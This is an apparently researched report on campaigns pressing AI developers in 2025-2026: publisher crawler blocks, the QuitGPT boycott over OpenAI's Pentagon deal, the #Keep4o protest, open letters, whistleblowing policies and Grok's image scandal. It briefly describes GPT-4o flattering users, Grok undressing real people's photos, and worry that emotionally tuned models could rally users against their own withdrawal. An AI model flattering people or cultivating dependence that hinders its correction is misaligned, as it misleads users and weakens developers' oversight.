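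On 3 June 2026 Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), ordered Google to let publishers keep their content out of its AI search features, which the CMA called a world first. Google began rolling out an opt-out control that week, and by 31 August it was available to every website worldwide, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026). Google says using it does not affect a site's ranking elsewhere in Search.

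Cloudflare is trying to force the same separation without a law. Since September, when a customer blocks training, Cloudflare also blocks crawlers that combine training with search, among which it names Googlebot and Microsoft's BingBot. Existing customers could opt out beforehand, and many must have been tempted to, since otherwise they would disappear from Google's search results.

### Which pressure moved the developers

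Developers offered their first opt-outs before the wave of refusals, so the refusals can't have caused them. European law probably had more influence. A 2019 directive lets companies copy web pages for data mining unless the owner has reserved the right in machine-readable form. A developer can more easily argue that an owner hasn't done so if there was a recognized way to opt out. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which most of the largest American and European developers have signed, also commits them to respect machine-readable preferences. The IETF's work on AI preferences began partly because of that code.

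Lawsuits have cost developers far more than robots.txt has. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a suit by authors, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The case did not involve crawler signals, because Anthropic had downloaded the books from pirate libraries. The judge, William Alsup, had already ruled that training on books the company had bought was fair use and that keeping pirated copies was not. The settlement therefore concerned piracy and gave news publishers no ruling that training on their open web pages is illegal. But it showed developers how much a copyright case could cost, which makes a licence look cheaper.

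News Corp openly relies on the threat of a lawsuit. Its chief executive, Robert Thomson, told CNBC in November 2026 that AI companies would pay for its journalism "or we'll sue you". Three of OpenAI's bots are on the Journal's approved list because OpenAI has a licence. Dow Jones, the Journal's publisher, has said that the refusal in robots.txt means everybody else needs to come and negotiate. In a case like this, the threat of a lawsuit gives developers a reason to do so.

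Publishers can block crawlers without going to court or relying on AI developers' goodwill. A crawler can ignore a notice for free, but its operator has to spend money on disguises to get past a block. People Inc., a large magazine publisher, went from blocking 2,000 bots to more than 30,000 when it began to block by default at the start of 2026. Its chief executive, Neil Vogel, had said the previous autumn that blocking AI crawlers through Cloudflare led large AI companies to negotiate. Vogel has an interest in saying so, but his account fits the rule that a company concedes when refusing would hurt it more than agreeing.

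Bots can still cheat by impersonating trusted bots or changing IP addresses. In response, Cloudflare withdraws trusted status from bots that abuse its signals, across all its customers' sites. This is the closest thing AI developers face to the nuclear utilities' insurer. But the most effective part of a decentralized campaign now depends on one company, which earns money from it and can quickly change the defaults for a large part of the web.

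The norm itself seems to explain only why most large developers keep their named training crawlers away from sites that refuse them. The companies split on cases where they thought they had an excuse, such as fetching pages for a user, and the developer of the most popular chatbot used the excuse. They also agreed to a common training signal just as training was becoming a smaller share of the traffic. Between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, training crawls fell by about 15% while visits by bots that look up pages for answers rose by about 33%, according to TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn*.

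Paul Bannister of the advertising firm Raptive calls the new signal "window dressing", pointing out that the companies have not promised to stop buying text from third-party scrapers or using Common Crawl. Compliance will also be harder to check than under the old signal. When a site refuses GPTBot by name, any visit from GPTBot in its server records is a visible violation. Under the shared signal, a company may still fetch the page for search and only promise not to train on it, so the publisher's records will look the same whether or not the company keeps its promise.

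## What users have achieved by leaving or complaining

Unlike publishers, who can withhold articles, most people who use a chatbot can only stop using it or complain. OpenAI's customers did both in 2025 and 2026, and three times the company changed something within days. The best-known case is the ChatGPT boycott of 2026, in which users were one of several groups pressing OpenAI. In the other two cases, users complained about how a model talked to them, and they did not all want the same thing.

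### How the boycott began

The QuitGPT boycott started in early February 2026, weeks before the dispute that made it famous. Its organisers first objected to political donations by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. He and his wife had given $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a fundraising group that supports President Trump, according to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026). The organisers also objected that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement was screening résumés with a tool built on an OpenAI model.

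Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral* describes a decentralized campaign that spread through Reddit, Instagram and websites where people pledged to cancel. The marketing expert Scott Galloway and the journalist Kara Swisher promoted it through their own campaign against technology companies that worked with the immigration agency. The actor Mark Ruffalo also helped publicise it.

QuitGPT promised to end its boycott when OpenAI's executives stopped donating to Trump, Republicans and the AI industry's political fund. OpenAI answered that employees who donate "speak for themselves and not OpenAI". The organisers soon counted 700,000 pledges, but OpenAI made no concessions. The demand also made the boycott partisan, which probably limited whom it could recruit, since players in Ehret's experiment stubbornly stuck to their own party's candidate.

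### Anthropic's refusal and OpenAI's deal

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to build prototype AI tools for the armed forces. Anthropic's terms ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon's head, ordered officials to add "any lawful use" language to AI contracts, which would have removed both limits.

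Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events using a later court opinion. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until the 27th to accept. Anthropic refused on the 26th, arguing that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. On the 27th Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the administration said it would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier whose products endanger national security. Hegseth made the formal finding on 3 March, and three days later the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

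Hours after the talks with Anthropic collapsed, OpenAI announced that it would supply the Pentagon's classified networks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had backed Anthropic's position earlier that week (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*). This fits the defection game, in which a company that turns away a customer hands the business to a rival.

OpenAI gave a different account in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The company said it wanted to calm the dispute and had asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms. It accepted "all lawful purposes" but listed the laws that already restrict surveillance and the policies that govern autonomous weapons. It also kept control of its safety filters and would run the models only in data centres. OpenAI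 claimed that these terms gave more protection than Anthropic's original contract.

### The weekend of 28 February

*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports estimates from Sensor Tower, a company that tracks app use. On Saturday 28 February, uninstalls of the ChatGPT app in the United States rose 295% from the day before. Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, reached first place in Apple's American App Store that day, up from 124th a month earlier. On 2 March, more Americans downloaded Claude than ChatGPT for the first time, and ChatGPT received more than 5,000 one-star reviews.

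The 295% rise in deletions started from a low base, because few people delete an app on an ordinary day. If one user in 2,000 normally does, a fourfold increase means one in 500. The number of Americans using the ChatGPT app fell by 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, but it was only 2% below the previous week's level, so much of the drop was probably a normal weekend dip.

The same movement was much larger relative to Claude's audience. ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times the size of Claude's, so if only 1% of ChatGPT's users had switched, Claude's audience would have grown by 60%. Revenue from subscriptions bought in the Claude app rose by 28% on the Friday and 25% on the Saturday. A boycott that barely affects a market leader can therefore considerably reward a small competitor that refused.

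### What OpenAI added to the contract

On Monday 2 March, Altman published a memo to his staff in which he wrote that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" and that the Pentagon deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy" (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*). The company published two new clauses the same day.

The original contract prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Critics pointed out that government agencies can legally buy phone location records and fitness app data, which AI could combine into a detailed picture of someone's life. Over the weekend Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, said the company could not stop an agency from buying such data. By Monday the new text prohibited "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with personal data bought commercially.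 Anthropic had reportedly sought a similar guarantee, and its insistence was one of the main reasons its own talks failed.

The amendment did not change the terms on autonomous weapons, as Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI observed while praising its surveillance language. The original clause still applied, and it stops the model from independently directing such weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Bullock had noted that the Pentagon can change its own policies whenever it likes. OpenAI replied that its contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today, and that a model running in a data centre can't power a fully autonomous weapon. Keeping the model in a data centre is a real obstacle, though a weapon with a reliable data link could perhaps take instructions from a distant computer.

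The new clauses also cover only intentional surveillance of Americans. If an analyst asked the model to map the contacts of a suspect abroad, and the answer included the movements of 200 people in Ohio, the Pentagon could say that it had not set out to monitor them. OpenAI added that military intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement to use its services, but the two published clauses do not mention these agencies.

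OpenAI said government rules prevented it from publishing the classified contract in full, so outsiders could not check the rest. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 3 March that the two sides had agreed on the surveillance language but had not formally signed it.

### The contract documents

In September, the news site The Intercept reported more evidence from over 400 pages of contract documents it obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. In one document, the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that would seldom refuse a military request.

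That phrase comes from P00003, an earlier modification of the 2025 prototype contract, rather than from the deal that set off the boycott, according to Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. OpenAI agreed to an expanded P00003 in a separate document that both sides signed on 6 February, three weeks before the classified deal. The modification and the classified deal are related, since SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) describes the March changes as revisions to the 2025 agreement, but they are different versions of that agreement.

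It is also uncertain whether OpenAI accepted the phrase. OpenAI and the Pentagon both say that the document was a draft and that OpenAI had the wording removed. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and no document it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that this document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI.

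The documents on the classified deal itself date from 27 February. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) found that OpenAI had agreed to place its engineers inside the military, including with commands in the field. OpenAI's documents have a section headed "System Oversight" that is entirely blacked out. The documents released for Google and xAI have no such section, but the government has yet to hand over their classified agreements. It is therefore too early to conclude that OpenAI won more oversight than its rivals.

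These papers predate the amendment of 2 March, so they can't show whether the Pentagon signed it. OpenAI said in September that its signed agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. Users who came back because of the amendment are relying on OpenAI's statement.

Users who left for Claude also moved to a company that supplied AI to the military. Anthropic had signed one of the four prototype contracts and objected to only two uses. The Wall Street Journal reported that American forces used Anthropic's models to help identify targets in Iran even after Hegseth's ban.

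### How many people took part

Early in March the organisers claimed that more than 1.5 million people had taken action. Farrant's *'Cancel ChatGPT'* explained that this included people who had cancelled a subscription, shared a boycott message on social media or signed up on the campaign's website. The Business Standard's *Over 2.5m users boycott ChatGPT after OpenAI-Pentagon deal* soon reported a larger number, and *Raving Against the Machine*, an undated newsletter article, credited the campaign with persuading over four million people to cancel. In June, Everything-PR still gave the February figure of 700,000.

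ChatGPT had about 1.1 billion monthly users in May, according to TechRadar's *The end of the AI honeymoon?*, so each of these counts is a small fraction of the total.

| Reported by | Campaign's figure | What it covers | Share of 1.1 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything-PR | 700,000 | Pledges to cancel | 0.06% |
| Farrant | 1.5 million | Cancellations, shares and sign-ups | 0.14% |
| The Business Standard | 2.5 million | Pledges, shares and app data | 0.23% |
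| *Raving Against the Machine* | 4 million | Described as cancellations | 0.36% |

All four figures appear to come from the campaign, and they count different things. Business Standard wrote that 2.5 million users had already left, but the campaign said on its banner only that they had "taken action", as the blog TechRounder pointed out. Somebody who shared a post, signed the website and deleted the app might be counted three times. OpenAI has not published how many users cancelled.

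Even if every participant had cancelled, the boycott would have been far below any threshold measured in an experiment. One threshold, a quarter of the group, would be 275 million ChatGPT users. The lowest share that converted a group of language models, one copy in 48, would be about 23 million. OpenAI changed its contract anyway because, like Shell, it only had to decide that refusing would be worse for it than agreeing.

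On money alone, that decision could have been close. If 500,000 of the participants had each been paying $20 a month and cancelled, OpenAI would have lost $120 million a year, slightly more than it could earn from the Pentagon contract, which was worth at most $200 million over two years. But that loss would have been only 0.6% of OpenAI's $20 billion annual revenue, and many of those customers would probably have returned.

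### Why OpenAI moved

OpenAI gave up very little in the amendment. It said the Pentagon already regarded mass domestic surveillance as illegal and had no plans to use the models for it. The Pentagon had just cut off one supplier and had good reason not to lose another. So fairly little pressure could have been enough to secure the amendment, and that pressure came from several sources.

OpenAI's own staff were the hardest group to ignore. A subscriber on a $20 monthly plan brings in $240 a year, while a senior researcher is very difficult to replace and could have left for Anthropic, also in San Francisco. Many staff had signed an open letter that supported Anthropic's refusal and opposed the supply-chain label. Townhall, a conservative news site, put the signatories at almost 500 from OpenAI and Google together. Leo Gao, who works on keeping advanced models under human control, publicly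 called the contract's extra restrictions "window dressing". Another researcher, Aidan McLaughlin, wrote that he did not think the deal "was worth it", in a post that nearly 500,000 people saw.

OpenAI had worried about staff before the crisis. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that earlier in February the company agreed to put ChatGPT on a Pentagon platform for "all lawful uses", but only after months of considering whether employees would accept this. So staff opinion did not amount to a veto on that occasion.

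Legal critics seem to have determined what the amendment said. The new text addressed purchased data, the gap that lawyers and policy experts had identified over the weekend. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said it had become clear that the original language "left legitimate questions unanswered", according to TechRadar. QuitGPT accused OpenAI of enabling killer robots as well as mass surveillance, but the company conceded nothing on weapons. Protesters brought mock killer robots to the Capitol on 6 March, four days after the amendment.

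People who left ChatGPT also had a competitor to switch to. Claude does much the same work, and Anthropic had recently added a feature for importing a user's stored memories. Anthropic's refusal also gave people a simple contrast between two companies, whereas boycotting the whole industry would have meant giving up chatbots. The contrast attracted reporters too, and news coverage predicts a boycott's success better than the number of people who join.

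The Decoder credited both the employees' criticism and the cancellations. Outsiders can't separate their effects because both happened over the same three days, but the campaign's results in February and March can be roughly compared. In February it had 700,000 pledges and a complaint about donations, and OpenAI did not give in. In March it had perhaps twice as many participants, along with dissenting staff, detailed legal criticism and a rival at the top of the App Store. The comparison is imperfect because the February demand concerned what executives did with their own money, which made it harder to grant. Still, the most likely explanation is that the departures put pressure on OpenAI to act quickly, while employees and lawyers identified specific problems.

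### After the boycott

Uninstalls later fell back close to their usual level. ChatGPT's share of the world market for AI assistants dropped to 46.4% in May, below half for the first time, while Google's Gemini reached 27.7% and Claude 10.3%. QuitGPT cited an earlier decline, from 87% to 65%, as evidence that the boycott was working. TechRadar said users were willing to switch because of better models, prices, connections with other software and company politics. It also noted that Google can offer Gemini to people who already use Android or Search.

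Some users who left ChatGPT may have undone their own protest by switching to Gemini, which QuitGPT recommended as one alternative. Google, like xAI, also agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. If users had punished every company that accepted the military's terms, refusing might have become the safer choice for all of them. Instead, users directed their anger mainly at OpenAI, which made its deal hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed.

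Anthropic's experience would not have encouraged a rival to copy it. The company says the supply-chain label cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Hegseth had applied the label under two laws, and courts ruled differently on each. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*) and blocked Trump's government-wide ban. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). The majority accepted that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during a military operation. Anthropic has asked that court to reconsider.

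A developer that considers refusing a government customer can now expect gratitude from some consumers and perhaps years of litigation. The consumers who supported the company could switch back at any time, while the government could exclude it from a whole market.

The campaign continued, and in June a youth-led version was urging people to delete ChatGPT as OpenAI considered selling shares to the public (Caswell, 2026, *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*). In September the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for a boycott of all generative AI in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (2026), arguing that the leading companies had no serious plan for its risks. His boycott asks for a much larger sacrifice than QuitGPT did. It would also leave users no competitor to switch to, so no company would gain from their departure.

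### Flattery and the return of GPT-4o

Users have had quicker success with complaints about the product itself. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and the new version praised people and agreed with them to excess, which researchers call sycophancy. Users complained, and OpenAI soon withdrew the update. This was easy because OpenAI could restore the previous version and hardly anybody defended the new one. Safety researchers, who worry that a flattering model will encourage bad decisions, wanted the same change as users who found the praise irritating.

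Four months later, many users wanted the opposite of what safety researchers wanted. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model and removed GPT-4o for most people. Users began protesting within hours under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days Altman restored GPT-4o as an option for paying customers.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts that used the hashtag over nine days. About 27% described an emotional bond with the model, and 13% said their work depended on it. One user called GPT-4o a "safe haven". Others had built their businesses around its habits and resented losing it without notice. Posts complaining that a choice had been taken away were more likely to mention users' rights, and Lai takes this as a sign that the forced switch turned private disappointment into a shared cause.

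Those 1,482 posts came from only 381 accounts. Many more people surely complained elsewhere, but the most vocal group in this successful campaign may have been tiny. OpenAI could meet their demand cheaply by keeping a model it already had. The protesters were also paying customers with one clear request, whereas QuitGPT's supporters objected to donations, immigration enforcement, weapons, advertisements and data centres.

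OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice, so the protest had kept it available for roughly six more months. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 original posts under the hashtag between August and March. Another wave of complaints did not bring the model back. OpenAI had explained the earlier reprieve as time for people to move their work to newer models, and by February it could say they had had that time.

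Some people concerned with safety were glad to see GPT-4o go. OpenAI had presented lower "emotional reliance" as one of GPT-5's improvements. A member of its technical staff who posts as Roon wrote in November 2025 that GPT-4o was "an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon". By "aligned" he meant acting as its makers and users ought to want. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who saw the protest itself as a danger, because a model tuned to people's emotions might lead them to oppose its withdrawal. If so, models that encourage more dependence will be harder for their makers to correct.

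People who rely on a product for work or comfort can reasonably ask for warning before it disappears, and AI safety doesn't require a company to withdraw it overnight. Wu argues that developers should consider what users lose when a model changes. A safety advocate could accept longer notice without wanting GPT-4o kept forever.

Other demands were harder to reconcile with caution. In September 2025 OpenAI began moving sensitive or emotional conversations to a different model, even when the user had chosen GPT-4o. OpenAI intended this as a safeguard, but people who had campaigned for the right to choose their model saw it as a repeat of GPT-4o's removal. Users who had found GPT-4o's warmth harmful had little reason to post under #Keep4o, and some had probably stopped using the model, so the company heard mainly from those who missed it.

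## What civil society campaigns have won from AI developers

Advocacy groups have few subscriptions to cancel and no archives to withhold, so they mostly rely on open letters, rankings and protests, and hope that journalists, politicians or a company's own staff will take up the cause. The table lists eight such efforts since 2023. Some had hardly any central organisation, and the efforts with the most supporters did not win the most from developers.

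| Campaign | Request | Size | Developers' response | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training models stronger than GPT-4 for six months | 31,810 signatures | No pause | Voluntary promises at the White House |
| Whistleblowing policies, from July 2025 | Publish the rules for staff who report problems | More than 35 signatories | Anthropic published; one company sent a legal threat | Four of six companies had still not published |
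| Letter to Google, August 2025 | Publish safety reports on a set timeline and name outside testers | 63 parliamentarians | Google named three testers | Google named testers for its next model, but critics found no safety results for a later upgrade |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and the public agrees | 134,015 signatures by August 2026 | No developer agreed | Development continued |
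| Safety scorecard, December 2025 edition | Answer the same questions as rivals | One institute | Five companies answered its survey | The best performers pulled further ahead |
| Grok's sexualised images, January 2026 | Stop Grok undressing real people | Outcry in several countries | xAI restricted image editing | EU ban from 2 December 2026 |
| Occupation of OpenAI's Washington office, August 2026 | Politicians should "Dump Big Tech" | Over 30 students | None reported | 13 arrests |
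| Resignations, September and October 2026 | Safety-minded staff should leave | A few prominent departures | OpenAI said it was strengthening its controls | Too early to tell |

### Requests to stop building

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from new technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, commonly known as the pause letter. Its signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, asked all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop voluntarily. They wrote "That point is now" in response to OpenAI's statement that independent review before training might be important "at some point".

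No laboratory paused. Six months later, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) argued that the organisers had failed to win a pause but had helped make it normal to express deep fears about AI. That could matter a good deal if many people had been hiding such fears, as Kuran's account of private opinion would suggest. Axios also linked the debate to the voluntary safety commitments that the White House obtained from technology executives that year. But ChatGPT had already made AI a political subject, so the White House might well have sought those commitments without the letter. The commitments were also much weaker than a pause, and Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, called them "not nearly up to the task".

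Reid Hoffman, who co-founded the AI company Inflection, thought the letter had done harm. He accused its authors of "virtue signaling" and said they had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade. Other critics thought the letter exaggerated what the models of 2023 could do. In his retrospective *The Pause Letter* (2024), Aguirre credited the letter with starting a global debate.

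The institute's next big letter, published in October 2025, was more ambitious. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists signatories including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon, Prince Harry, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. In its *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, the Center for AI Safety called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The Center counted more than 50,000 signatures soon after the launch, and the total had reached 134,015 by August 2026.

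The institute published a poll alongside the statement. Of the Americans polled, 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the existing unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That overstates the result, because the 95% must include people who had no firm view or wanted only modest rules. The relevant figure is 64%, which is still a clear majority.

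No frontier developer has agreed to the prohibition. This is unsurprising under the concession rule, since agreeing would mean giving up the product a company's investors are paying for, while people signing the statement does the company no harm. The statement is also aimed at least as much at governments as at companies, so judging it by what companies did is a little unfair. The leading laboratories did endorse a slower pace in September 2026, but they were answering an essay by a rival's chief executive. The two letters may have made it easier for them to say so in public, but nobody has shown that the letters caused the endorsement.

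### Google's late safety report

Much smaller campaigns have obtained more when they asked companies to disclose something. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google and other developers promised to be open about how they tested their models and whether outsiders such as governments took part. On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. According to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development, Google published a model card on 16 April, a short document on how it built and tested the model, which did not mention outside testers. On 28 April Google added that outsiders had tested the model, but did not name them.

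PauseAI's British volunteers emailed their members of parliament, and 63 parliamentarians from more than ten parties signed PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the head of Google's AI laboratory. They asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, even if the company labels it "experimental", to publish a timeline for future safety reports, and to say which outsiders tested each model and when.

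In the spring, Google refused to tell journalists whether the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had been involved. When TIME asked about the letter in August, Google named three outside firms, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and admitted that it had given the institute the model only after releasing it, according to *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*. The letter that prompted this disclosure had 63 signatures, compared with about 132,000 on the superintelligence statement.

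A Google spokesperson said the company was fulfilling its commitments but gave no timeline (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google did not admit any wrongdoing.

Google did better with its next major model. In November it published Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), and the following month Google DeepMind (2025) named the same three firms among those that had tested its models, including Gemini 3. A parliamentary question in January 2026, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), was based on the assumption that the UK institute had received Gemini 3 before its release. The minister declined to say which models the institute tests. But critics could find no safety results with Google's upgrade of Gemini 3 Deep Think early that year. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* quotes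 one of them, Nathan Calvin, asking whether he had missed the document.

Some of this would have happened without the letter. Google had promised a longer report on Gemini 2.5 Pro in May and published it in June, two months before the parliamentarians wrote. California passed SB 53 in September, which gave every large developer a legal reason to take its safety documents more seriously. The change most likely due to the campaign is that Google disclosed the names of the testers, which it had withheld through several rounds of reports.

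### Whistleblowing policies

In July 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit founded in Berlin, began pressing AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, which set out how employees can report wrongdoing and what protects them afterwards. AIWI's *AI Companies* lists the minimum it wanted published, including the full policy, the people and kinds of wrongdoing it covers, and employees' right to go to someone outside the company.

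When the campaign launched, OpenAI was the only one of six leading companies that had published its whistleblowing policy, according to the Whistleblowing International Network's *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies*. The campaign didn't prompt OpenAI to publish, because OpenAI had done so before the launch. In May 2024, according to The Information, the press discovered that OpenAI had been making departing employees promise not to criticise it if they wanted to keep their vested shares. OpenAI published its policy that October.

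Anthropic became the second company to publish its whistleblowing policy. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) welcomed the policy but wanted parts of it clarified, including how far it covers research partners. According to the policy, the law protects employees from retaliation if they report internally that Anthropic has broken its own safety framework. This is useful because outsiders usually can't see such a breach.

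AIWI's campaign probably deserves part of the credit for Anthropic publishing its whistleblowing policy. AIWI had been lobbying companies in public and in private for months by then, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, and no law required Anthropic to publish the policy. But Anthropic might have done so anyway. It told the Future of Life Institute in a 2025 survey that it expected to share more soon, and its lawyers were presumably already reviewing these rules because SB 53 protects employees who raise concerns.

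The other four companies had still not published their policies. One company, which The Information did not name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter. Google said in the institute's survey that it had a public policy, but it linked to its general code of conduct and mentioned "several internal policies". AIWI lists what a published policy must contain, which makes it harder for a company to present an answer like Google's as compliance.

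Publishing a policy also exposes it to criticism. Transformer found that OpenAI's policy offered few specific guarantees. It also pointed out that reports went through the legal team, which would have to defend the company against the same complaint. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a revised version.

### Scorecards

The Future of Life Institute also grades developers on their safety practices. It sends them all the same questions and publishes the answers side by side, so readers can see which questions a company left blank. The institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) shows that one company chose to skip the section. Its *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that the longest uninterrupted access OpenAI gave an outside evaluator before releasing a model was between two and three weeks. OpenAI also let some evaluators test versions without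 the usual safety filters, which can hide dangerous abilities that a determined user might later access.

A scorecard like this lets rivals compare themselves without an agreement. Five leading companies answered the survey for the first time for the December 2025 edition, which is a gain in disclosure, although many of their answers refer to documents that were already public. The institute also reported that the top performers were widening their lead, whereas in a norm cascade the laggards would have been catching up.

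### Why disclosure is easier to win

Disclosure is a much smaller concession for a developer than a halt, and the campaigns for it could also point to a promise or a rival's example. Google's critics only had to ask it to do what it had promised in Seoul, and AIWI could show other developers what OpenAI had published. No developer had promised to pause or had already done so.

Disclosure does not limit what a company builds. Google could publish test results showing that a model is dangerous and release the model the same day. A safety report's value depends on whether a regulator, a large customer or the company's own staff will act on it, so someone who thinks superintelligence could kill everybody may reasonably see disclosure as a minor win. It is still worth having, because safety reports give later campaigns evidence they need.

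### Sexualised images and an EU ban

In January 2026 people discovered that Grok, xAI's chatbot, would alter photographs of real women, and some children, to show them nearly undressed. Users posted the results on X, a social network that xAI's owner also controls. After an international outcry, xAI first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, then said that Grok would stop putting real people into revealing clothes.

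xAI would probably not have done this so soon by itself, because it had promoted Grok as less restricted than other chatbots. But regulators in several countries were threatening action in the same weeks, so public anger was not the only pressure. The British government later extended its online safety law to cover AI chatbots.

The European Union went further and banned AI "nudification" apps. The ban, which also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, began to apply on 2 December 2026, the European Commission announced that month. It came in the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the EU's AI Act. The same amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, *The National Law Review* reported in July. A campaign about harm to an identifiable victim can win a rule quickly, but the rule may cover little beyond that harm.

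### Occupying an office and leaving a job

On 10 August 2026 more than 30 students occupied the lobby of the Washington building where OpenAI has its lobbying office. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that they stayed for two hours with a banner reading "Stop Stealing Our Future" until police arrested 13 of them. The climate group Sunrise Movement organised the protest with QuitGPT, which had led the ChatGPT boycott. It was one of a series of actions across more than 20 states urging politicians to "Dump Big Tech".

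That demand was addressed to politicians, so OpenAI could not have met it. One organiser spoke of jobs after college, clean drinking water and bought elections in a single sentence. Those worries may attract more people than a request about safety reports would, but a company can't tell which concession would satisfy the campaigners.

Protesters who break the law also risk discrediting others. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices in late 2025 after an alleged threat by an activist said to be a senior member of Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, on the "radical flank", researchers' term for a movement's confrontational activists. They can draw attention that helps moderate groups, or they can taint the whole movement. Rogers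 gives Insulate Britain as an example of activists who helped moderates. Its members blocked major roads and were unpopular. They said they had failed, but more moderate groups then won changes in home insulation policy.

Employees have more influence over a company than outside protesters do. Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* reports that Google withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI with drones, after its workers protested. The concession did not keep Google out of military work permanently, and the company has now agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks.

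In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to the risk surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, though he thought current models posed little risk. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI said it was strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to. It may already have been doing both, and it is too soon to say whether the resignations changed anything.

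On 8 October Bengio published a post titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Researchers are scarce, so losing many of them would hurt the companies. Some activists also suspect that safety teams lend respectability to companies that would race ahead regardless, which they call "safetywashing".

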